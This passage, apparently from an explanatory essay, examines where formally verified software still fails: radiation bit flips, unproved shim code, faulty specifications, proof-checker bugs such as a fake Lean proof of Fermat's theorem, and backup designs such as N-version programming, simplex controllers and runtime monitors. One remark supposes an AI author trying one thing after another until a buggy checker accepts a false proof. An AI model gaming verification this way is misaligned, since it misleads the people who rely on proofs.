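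Programmers can add further protection. The A380's landing gear software, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted. For the number 3, the copies would be 00000011, 00000011 and 11111100. If a flip changes one copy, the program can detect the disagreement and restore the value from the other two. Official guidance accompanying DO-178C also suggests repeating calculations, filtering input data and not assuming that working memory is accurate.

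A new software version can make a bit flip caused by a particle strike more dangerous, even though it cannot change how often particles hit the chip. For example, it might keep a critical value in only one copy, hold it for longer before refreshing it, or use it in a calculation that no other computer checks.

### What investigators know about L104

Airbus has not said publicly what changed in L104. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, guesses that it added a function whose results the other computers did not check, and that the software lacked enough protection of its own, such as triple copies. Airbus's remedy was to return to L103+, which suggests that the software made the difference but doesn't show which protection was missing.

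The particle strike is also an inference. Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and, according to SIDC, ruled out everything except a flipped bit. A flip leaves no damage to examine, so direct evidence may be impossible to get. SIDC adds that no burst of solar particles was under way on 30 October, which makes a cosmic ray more likely than the solar radiation Airbus mentioned, but the repair would be the same for either.

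The US investigators have so far only called the design of the ELAC software "a possible contributing factor". Their published record still listed the investigation as ongoing in August 2026, and neither they nor the BEA, EASA or Airbus appear to have published a fuller explanation since the spring. Whatever the investigators conclude, radiation at cruising altitude was a known danger, and EASA and the FAA had both published guidance on it years earlier.

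### What Airbus has proved about its software

Airbus uses formal methods more than most manufacturers, but no public record shows that it used them on L104, so the case counts as certified without known formal proof. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes what the company had adopted by about 2009 but does not mention the A320 or its ELACs. Airbus had replaced some unit tests with proofs of individual C functions, and it also used two tools to analyse the compiled program. aiT uses a model of the processor to compute an upper limit on how long each task can take. Stackanalyzer computes how much memory a task's stack can need, to rule out an overflow.

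Researchers had also applied Astrée to flight control software from the A340 in 2003 and the A380 in 2004. According to Miné's lecture slides, Astrée raised no alarms, which amounts to a proof that errors such as overflows and division by zero cannot occur. Among these programs and a model of the ATV's software, the largest had 860,000 lines, and the longest analysis took about 40 hours. Airbus was still evaluating Astrée for routine use when Souyris and colleagues wrote.

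These impressive results concern particular properties. Souyris and colleagues said that no affordable industrial method could prove that a whole avionics program in C met its requirements. They also expected that regulators would always require tests on real hardware, and noted that these help find hardware defects. Tests on the ground would seldom catch a problem like JetBlue's by chance, though, because particles are rarer there. Engineers would have to flip bits deliberately and see what the software does.

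### Proofs assume that memory keeps its contents

Even a complete proof that L104 met its requirements could have missed the danger, because proofs about programs usually assume that a stored value stays the same until the program changes it. Suppose a controller runs two instructions:

x := the requested elevator angle, limited to between −10° and 10°

send x to the elevator

A proof that the elevator never receives an angle beyond 10° uses a standard rule for assignments, due to the computer scientist Tony Hoare:

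{P[e/x]} x := e {P}.

Under the proof's assignment rule, if a statement P is true of the value e before the assignment, it is true of x afterwards. The limited angle lies between −10° and 10°, so x does too, and so does the angle the program sends. But if a particle flips a bit after the assignment and before the program sends x, x can change from 3 to 67, and the program sends 67. The proof is correct, but its rule assumes a machine on which such a bit flip cannot happen.

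Bouissou and colleagues write that an Astrée proof covers all possible behaviours of a program, and more, in all possible environments. This is true of the behaviours that the rules of C allow, which do not include an ordinary variable changing by itself.

Engineers can include bit flips in the model. They might keep three copies of x, assume that at most one copy changes between checks, and prove that a majority vote always recovers the right value. This replaces the assumption of perfect memory with a weaker one, whose chance of failing they can estimate. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that two or more change is about three in a trillion. But the program has to store the result of the vote before sending it, and a flip can corrupt it there. To catch that error, the aircraft needs a check outside the program, such as a comparison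 with another computer.

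## Bugs found in software with formal proofs

The code that failed in the accidents described so far had no formal proofs, so those accidents are little evidence of how well code with such proofs works. Researchers have tested this more directly by searching for bugs in a compiler, three distributed systems, a compression library and a cryptographic library, all with machine-checked proofs.

None of these programs steers a vehicle, but their proofs rest on the same kinds of assumptions as proofs about software that does. They are also open to inspection, unlike an airliner's software. All of them count as partly formally verified.

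### Random programs for CompCert

CompCert translates C programs into machine code, and a machine-checked proof covers most of the steps. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions, each of which printed a checksum of its variables at the end. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler that produced that version had probably compiled the program incorrectly.

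This works only if every program has exactly one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with undefined effects and 52 more where the compiler may choose among several effects. Much of Csmith's code is there to avoid them.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid programs. Several of these compilers are routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, and they point out that a faulty compiler can undermine even Airbus's verification of its flight controls.

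CompCert's first silent error was in this expression, where x is an unsigned number:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the result should be 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors gave 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which interprets the C source and which the proof did not cover.

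Two more bugs came from the mathematical description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction stores the amount of stack memory to reserve in 16 bits, so the number cannot go below −32,768. The description omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs next, would reject such numbers, and it rejected this one. The group also found a handful of crashes.

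Csmith found bugs in every other compiler's middle end, which rewrites programs to make them faster. It found none in CompCert's middle end, which had been proved correct. After the first bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had found no wrong translations in the development version after about six years of processor time.

That is strong evidence for the proved part. The group had designed Csmith to find middle-end bugs and compared CompCert with other compilers, so a mistake in CompCert's own specification would have been as detectable as any other. The evidence doesn't cover features that Csmith could not yet generate, including floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers.

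### Three distributed systems

A distributed system can keep copies of the same data on several servers in case one fails. The servers follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, and programmers often get such protocols wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code and proof.

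The group read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems with a fuzzer, a program that supplies random or distorted inputs. Their fuzzer duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
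| Shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost the data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool could approve a false proof |

Most of the shim-layer bugs could crash or hang a server. Some came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but Chapar sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. Others were ordinary programming mistakes. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not stop clients from putting line breaks inside a command, so a client could insert extra commands.

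One of the 11 bugs caused a crash in code that Verdi had generated from its proved source. When a server came back after missing more than 500,000 requests, a recursive function listed them all and ran out of stack memory. The proof covered what the function computed but not how much memory it used. The returning server could crash the others one after another in the same way.

The gap in IronFleet's specification had not caused any harm, because the code discarded duplicate requests. But the group disabled this behaviour by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. A request to add one to a counter would then add two if the network duplicated the packet. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that their definition of correct behaviour did not require duplicate requests to be discarded.

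IronFleet's build tool could approve any program, even one that asserted something false. It searched the prover's output for the number of errors, found zero, and stopped before reaching a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. The prover crashed on the group's machines because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries. Another of the tools reported success if the user interrupted it. None of these bugs was in the part of the tools that does the logical reasoning.

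For comparison, the group sampled 555 bug reports, filed over one year, from four widely used systems without proofs. Only 12 concerned the protocol, though every system had at least one. At that rate, finding no protocol bugs among 16 would be unremarkable. However, most of the 555 reports concerned storage engines and management tools, which the prototypes largely lacked, so the 58 reports about communication, recovery, logging or the protocol are a closer comparison. Protocol bugs made up 12 of those 58, and at that ratio one would expect about three alongside the 11 bugs in the shim layers. The calculation is rough, since the group searched for one set of bugs and took the other from users' reports, but it supports the group's view that the proofs made a difference.

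The studies of distributed systems and compilers do not show that proof was the best use of the effort. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques using the same resources. Neither study made that comparison.

### lean-zip and its round trip

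In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. They also proved a theorem about it. For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

The theorem means that compressing a file and decompressing the result always returns the original. A later version, shown in Lean's slides from June 2026, lets the user choose the size limit.

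The theorem alone does not show that lean-zip implements the compression format, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. lean-zip therefore also needs its proofs about the format and its ordinary tests. The theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced, but an attacker can supply any file.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the library. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent hunting for bugs would not give up on learning that the code had a proof. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, 105,823,818 runs in all, and found two bugs.

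One was in Lean's runtime, a body of C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It keeps the sum in 64 bits, so the count starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

n + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the runtime stores as 23.

A bug in Lean 4 caused it to reserve only a few bytes of memory and then let a program read in more data than fit, overwriting whatever came next. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 released before it was found.

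The other bug was in lean-zip itself, in the code that reads ZIP archives. This code takes the size of the compressed data from the file's header and requests that much memory without checking whether the file is that big. A header that gives a size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about the archive-reading code.

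The agent found no memory errors in the proved code in 105 million runs, but this is weaker evidence for the proofs than the number of runs might suggest. Its tools checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. If lean-zip had produced the wrong output without crashing, the fuzzers would probably not have detected it.

### The dispute over libcrux

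The Paris firm Cryspen developed libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust, and promoted it as formally verified. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that it could generate different keys and signatures from the same starting value on different computers. Some processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses. The substitute code for those processors had no proof, and it passed the wrong arguments.

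In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic code, published further bugs in libcrux and related libraries. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) lists five, all in code without a proof. Two of them were:

- The library hpke-rs numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. After about 4.3 billion messages under one key the numbers would start again from zero, and repeated numbers can expose messages, as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. The code did check for overflow, but against a value that the counter could never reach.
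- One malformed message could crash a program that used libcrux's protocol for pre-shared keys. The proved decryption routine correctly returned an error, but the unproved code around it treated any error as fatal. The right error handling was there, commented out.

Kobeissi argued that users take "formally verified" to describe the whole library, when it applies only to a core surrounded by ordinary code. Careful review and testing would have caught these bugs, and Kobeissi thought Cryspen had neglected both in favour of proof.

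Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, responded on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that a library with proofs can still have bugs, and that proofs let reviewers concentrate on the unproven parts. libcrux was a young, pre-release library. Only some of its modules had proofs, and the code repository recorded which ones. Bhargavan admitted to writing the faulty substitute code.

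Bhargavan also described an older library, HACL\*, which Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from proved source, and 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect this code to different platforms. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, and users more often found bugs in the unproved C. Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

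Kobeissi's reply reported three. One concerned ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into d bits. To decompress a number y, it calculates 3329y/2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually do this by adding half the divisor and rounding down, so the correct formula is

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

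The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down. That is the correct constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it into decompression. With d = 4, the specification decompressed y = 0 to 104 instead of 0, and y = 1 to 312 instead of 208.

The specification also left out a conversion between two ways of representing polynomials. The third error was in a proof, where a lemma stated that a routine returning numbers from 0 to 4095 returned only numbers that fit in a single bit.

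The Rust program that people ran was correct in all three places, so the proof checker should have reported a conflict. According to Symbolic Software, it did not, because Cryspen's build files set it to accept slow modules without checking them, and no automated script turned on the full check. A status page nevertheless listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the repository required reverifying all the code. If Kobeissi read the build files correctly, this was not true of these modules.

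Both sides had a point. Kobeissi had not shown that any proved part of the program behaved wrongly, but Cryspen's page was wrong about what Cryspen had proved. The code was correct and the specification was wrong, so a proof that the code met the specification could not have succeeded. The error matters because people rely on a proof in the belief that somebody has checked it.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs as of June. Nine were in code without a proof. One of these, which mixed up the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but thought Amazon managed them better by documenting the limits clearly and running the proofs automatically.

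The two sides also disagreed over conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) says Cryspen closed four of Kobeissi's proposed fixes and blocked the company's account. Kobeissi says Cryspen's chief executive later copied and merged the fixes. Cryspen's advisory on the counter, reproduced in Wiz's *GHSA-g433-pq76-6cmf*, does credit Kobeissi with reporting it first. Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". The remark also appears in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side. Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* quotes a critic who thought Kobeissi's campaign was disproportionate and Cryspen had done nothing objectionable.

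Cryspen's proof work had also benefited others. While verifying its ML-KEM code, the firm noticed that several other libraries divided secret numbers. Division takes a varying amount of time, which can reveal the secret to anyone who measures it. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan's OpenSSL Conference slides, presents the discovery as a result of formal verification. Symbolic Software's own library had the same flaw.

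### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Cryspen's false lemma survived because the checker was instructed to skip it. A checker can also approve a false statement because the checker itself has a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a very short "proof" that Lean 4.33.1 marks as correct.

Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition, or it can compile the expression into machine code and run it, which is much faster. The `native_decide` command adds the compiled program's answer to the proof as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Anyone who relies on such a proof is therefore trusting the compiler and the compiled code as well as the logic.

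The two methods disagreed on one function, which extracts part of a text. Given a request for one byte at an extremely high position, the function as defined returns an empty text, because nothing is there, but the compiled version returned the whole text. The fake proof applies the function to the words "a truly marvelous proof" and derives that the result is both empty and the whole phrase. In ordinary logic, anything follows from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

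The bug was in compiled library code, not in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof. It does not cast doubt on Anthropic's computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is a separate work of 13 million lines. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and for the fake proof it lists the extra axiom from `native_decide`. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report and completed it five days later.

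The front end, which handles what the user types, has had a similar bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that before version 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success even though the kernel had not checked any theorem.

### Bugs in the kernel, and second opinions

Kernel bugs are more serious because they can allow a false proof that uses no suspicious axiom. Several were disclosed in 2026. The release notes from Lean (2026) for 28 July describe one in which the kernel failed to check part of an expression when handling nested data types. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, told a security mailing list that this bug allowed a proof of 0 = 1 with no axioms and with full checking switched on. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, found with the help of an AI model, and its September release fixed three more found through adversarial testing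 with AI.

One of Lean's defences against false proofs is a tool called comparator, which checks a proof against a short list of permitted axioms and bans `native_decide`. It would therefore have rejected the fake proof of Fermat's theorem. It also stops attacks in which a hostile program tampers with Lean while the kernel is running in the same process. But it could not protect against the bug of 28 July, which was in the kernel's rules for checking a proof.

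Catching a proof that Lean's official kernel wrongly accepts requires a different kernel. Lean can export a finished proof as plain data for other programs to check. Chris Bailey wrote one such checker, nanoda, in Rust, and another, lean4lean, is written in Lean. These programs share little code with the official kernel, so if a bug makes one accept an invalid proof, another will usually reject it.

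A deliberate attack can defeat two checkers at once. The bug of 28 July first appeared in a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both by placing an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted where Lean's kernel did not check. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, because its bug had been fixed a week earlier. In another case, Lean's developers report that nanoda accepted the same bogus proof as the official kernel, though they believe lean4lean would not have.

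Whether bugs in a proof checker's kernel matter depends on who wrote the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of about one critical bug a year in Rocq (then called Coq), the checker used for the CompCert compiler. One such bug allowed a proof of "false" from any data type with more than 255 variants. Monniaux and Boulmé are not very worried about CompCert, because its developers would have had to hit such a bug by accident, in a way that let through a wrong optimisation and also escaped testing. That reasoning doesn't apply to an author, human or AI, who tries one thing after another until the checker accepts something.

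Other verification tools have similar problems. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing led to 50 repairs in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, and that Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith. Researchers have also found bugs in the compiler for Dafny, the language IronFleet is written in.

One remedy is to prove the checker correct too. *Keel* (2026) does this for a checker that runs inside the Linux kernel and decides whether small programs from users are safe to load. The project ran Keel and an existing unproven checker on the same altered proofs, and the differences in their answers exposed several bugs in the older checker. A 180-byte proof file could make the older checker read from an invalid address inside the operating system. Keel rejected such files with an error code. Keel's correctness still relies on the C compiler and real memory behaving as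 the proof's mathematical model describes, which the tests with altered proofs partly checked.

### Where the bugs were

| Study | Code without a proof | Specification, proof text or model of the machine | Tools and runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, on CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| kirancodes.me, on lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kobeissi, on libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |

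The table leaves out CompCert's crashes. Its first column includes Verdi's stack overflow, a borderline case because it happened in code generated from proved source. Of the 39 bugs, 27 were in code without a proof. None of the 39 involved running code that broke a property someone had proved and checked.

Part of this pattern is true by definition. If code breaks a property that it provably has, the fault must be in the specification, the model or the tools, and the bug gets counted there. It is more informative that the proved code also did what outsiders wanted. The Csmith researchers compared CompCert with other compilers, and Fonseca and colleagues judged the servers by their own understanding of the protocols. Both groups wanted to find bugs, looked for a long time, and found plenty in nearby unproved code.

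Small size and simplicity don't fully explain why the proved parts had no bugs. Optimisation passes and replication protocols are among the harder things to program, and in HACL\* the proved source produced 75 times as much code as the part where users found most of the bugs. But it is easy to specify what these programs should do, so the studies provide no evidence about how a proved controller would perform in a job that is harder to specify.

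The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest where to test. They note that the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs relied on. The tests they built for just these parts detected 13 of the bugs. In a car or a spacecraft, a proof also depends on assumptions about sensors, motors and the weather, and engineers cannot test all of these before the system goes into use.

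## Backup systems and monitors for when a proof's assumptions fail

Engineers who cannot check every assumption in advance can design a system to survive when one turns out to be false. They can add spare computers, separately written programs, or a simple controller that takes over from a complicated one.

### Voting among copies

A common arrangement is to run three computers and use the majority's answer. If each computer independently breaks down on a flight with probability p, the chance that at least two do so is about 3p². If p is one in 10,000, that chance is about three in 100 million.

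Duplicate backups protect against worn-out parts, but identical programs with the same inputs make the same mistake together, as Ariane 5's two inertial units did. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, operating experience with nuclear control systems shows that software faults present in every copy are the main threat of simultaneous failure.

N-version programming replaces identical copies of a program with programs that separate teams write from the same specification. Airbus used two such programs for the A310's slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected. Swedish State Railways used a similar design in Gothenburg, where a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red.

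### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The case for N-version programming depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

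Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, when only about 127 such tests would be expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, when less than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two tests.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Such mistakes make programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If the failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together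 once in four million inputs, but in this example they fail together once in 4,000.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment were students working casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA experiment that supposedly contradicted Knight and Leveson's result had not tested whether programs failed independently, and its 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms. NASA later collected the same kind of data from 20 programs written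 under a process close to UCLA's, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The objection about size is stronger, since these programs had only a few hundred lines, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Majority voting among three of their programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, but if the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen much further, to about 0.000001.

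For the most critical systems, nobody can measure the benefit of diverse backup software in advance. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates these systems require. Experience in service is more encouraging. By 2012, Airbus's flight controls had apparently had no critical failure in any part that used diverse software. The angle-of-attack logic that caused the dive on Qantas Flight 72 had no diverse backup.

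Separate teams working from the same specification also share its errors. Three independent versions of MCAS, all written to Boeing's requirements, would all have pushed the nose down. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again because language models have made extra versions cheap, but those versions would still share any errors in the specification.

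### The simplex design

The simplex design pairs a complex, unverifiable controller with a simple, verified one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the idea with sorting. A fast, unverified program may rearrange a list but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

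A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the best one. But the system only has to check whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. The state of a car moving at 20 m/s towards a wall one metre away is admissible because the car has not hit anything, but it is not recoverable because the car cannot stop in time.

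The car from the braking proof can serve as an example. Its simple controller brakes at rate b, so its state is recoverable when 2bd > v². A decision module, which also needs to be verified, runs once every T seconds:

1. The complex controller, which might be a neural network, proposes an acceleration u.
2. The decision module calculates the speed and distance at the end of the cycle if the car obeys: v′ = v + uT and d′ = d − vT − uT²/2.
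3. If 2bd′ > v′², the simple controller could still stop the car, and the command goes through.
4. Otherwise the simple controller brakes.

With the earlier values of 20 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the module lets the car accelerate at 2 m/s² when the wall is 36.1 metres away. At 35.4 metres it blocks that acceleration but would let the car hold its speed. At 35 metres it blocks both, and the car brakes.

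If the car starts in a recoverable state, it is still in one after every cycle, so it never reaches the wall. This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the complex controller. With a simplex design, engineers therefore don't have to verify the most complicated code or show that it matches a model, but the specification, the environment assumptions and the trusted base still have to be right.

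The module also needs a rule for returning control to the complex controller. Once the car brakes, the complex controller's commands soon become acceptable again, and the car might switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the simple controller stay active for a minimum time, long enough for the vehicle to become stable.

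For a real vehicle, finding the recoverable states is usually the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that how well the switching rule works depends on how well engineers know this set of states. If they underestimate the set, the simple controller takes over needlessly, and if they overestimate it, the switch can come too late.

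Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. Its simpler secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been used for decades. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Trust in the secondary controller comes from experience with those control laws, and Sha does not report a proof.

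### A bound for two unequal channels

In the early 1990s, the question of how much safety a simple backup adds came up at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two systems could shut down its reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly call it faultless, and it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor had to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

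Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call each such system a channel and derive a bound from the idea of perfect software, which Rushby also applied to certification:

1. The reactor fails to shut down only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so this can happen only if the simple channel is imperfect.
3. At worst, an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

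Therefore

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

Multiplying two failure rates would repeat the error that Knight and Leveson exposed, because a demand that defeats one channel is probably hard for the other too. Here, one factor is instead the probability that the simple channel has a flaw, and whether it has one does not depend on the demand. Once that probability and the complex channel's failure rate are known, learning that the simple channel has a flaw does not change the probability that the complex channel will fail on a given demand.

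If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. Testing can support a figure like 10⁻³ if each kind of demand is as common in the tests as in real use. The 1% is a judgement based on the simple channel's simplicity, proofs and tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider anything from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers.

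The bound makes several assumptions:

- Either channel can reach a safe state without the other, and little machinery connects them.
- Perfection covers the specification as well as the code, so a machine-checked proof makes it more likely but does not establish it.
- The assessors' doubts about the two channels are separate. In practice, if the complex channel fails in testing, they may suspect that both teams misunderstood the requirements.

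To account for doubts shared by both channels, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common cause makes both fail. British nuclear guidance does not accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for such causes. With C at that level, the total in the example rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the figures for both the complex and simple channels to 10⁻⁴ cuts their product a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but only halves the total. Once both channels are good, most of the remaining risk lies in what they share, so better proofs about either one hardly help.

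An aircraft cannot shut down in flight as a reactor can, so Littlewood and Rushby also analyse a runtime monitor that checks a complex system and raises an alarm for the rest of the aircraft to act on. The rate of undetected failures is at most the complex system's failure rate times the chance that the monitor is imperfect, plus the rate of failures from anything the two share. Aviation guidance already suggests that a Level C system with a Level A monitor can perform a Level A function.

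### What a monitor depends on

A monitor can do harm by acting when it should not. On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor that checked for faults in the electronics carrying flight data treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as an impossible reading. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor met its specification, which did not cover a stalled aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor for that system.

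A monitor can also detect a problem and have no effect because another system discards its warning. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the fuel pumps could not send its commands. An independent monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel computers had reported their own failure, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

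In the car, a false speed reading gives the decision module the same wrong input as the complex controller. On a wet road, the module hands over too late because it overestimates how hard the simple controller can brake. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) therefore recommends that developers examine everything the two controllers share, including sensors, power, processors and timing, and show that the switch comes early enough.

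*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the simple controller run correctly in every control cycle. If the complex program can overwrite their memory or use up their processor time, it can disable this safeguard.

A backup system also needs a safe state to fall back to. NASA could switch off the Remote Agent because the spacecraft was safe without it. The protective action for Alice, the driverless van, was braking, which helped strand it in the junction. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors for autonomous vehicles mostly check for immediate dangers, such as collisions, rather than checking whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

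### Runtime assurance in flight

Engineers call the use of such monitors and backups runtime assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the simplex design for systems that contain neural networks because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified. Interest in runtime assurance is also growing in aviation. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced flights in which an AI agent controlled a modified F-16 while a person supervised it.

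An automatic supervisor called Guardrails had flown on another modified F-16, the X-62 VISTA, in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests on five flights over Edwards Air Force Base. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force.

Guardrails blends the two sources of commands instead of switching between them:

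command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin that would remain if the backup manoeuvre, a level U-turn, began immediately, and β sets how sharply Guardrails intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 as h falls to zero, at which point the backup has full control. A jet flying at 200 m/s and banked at 60° turns with a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so if it is heading straight for a boundary, it has to start the turn at least that far away.

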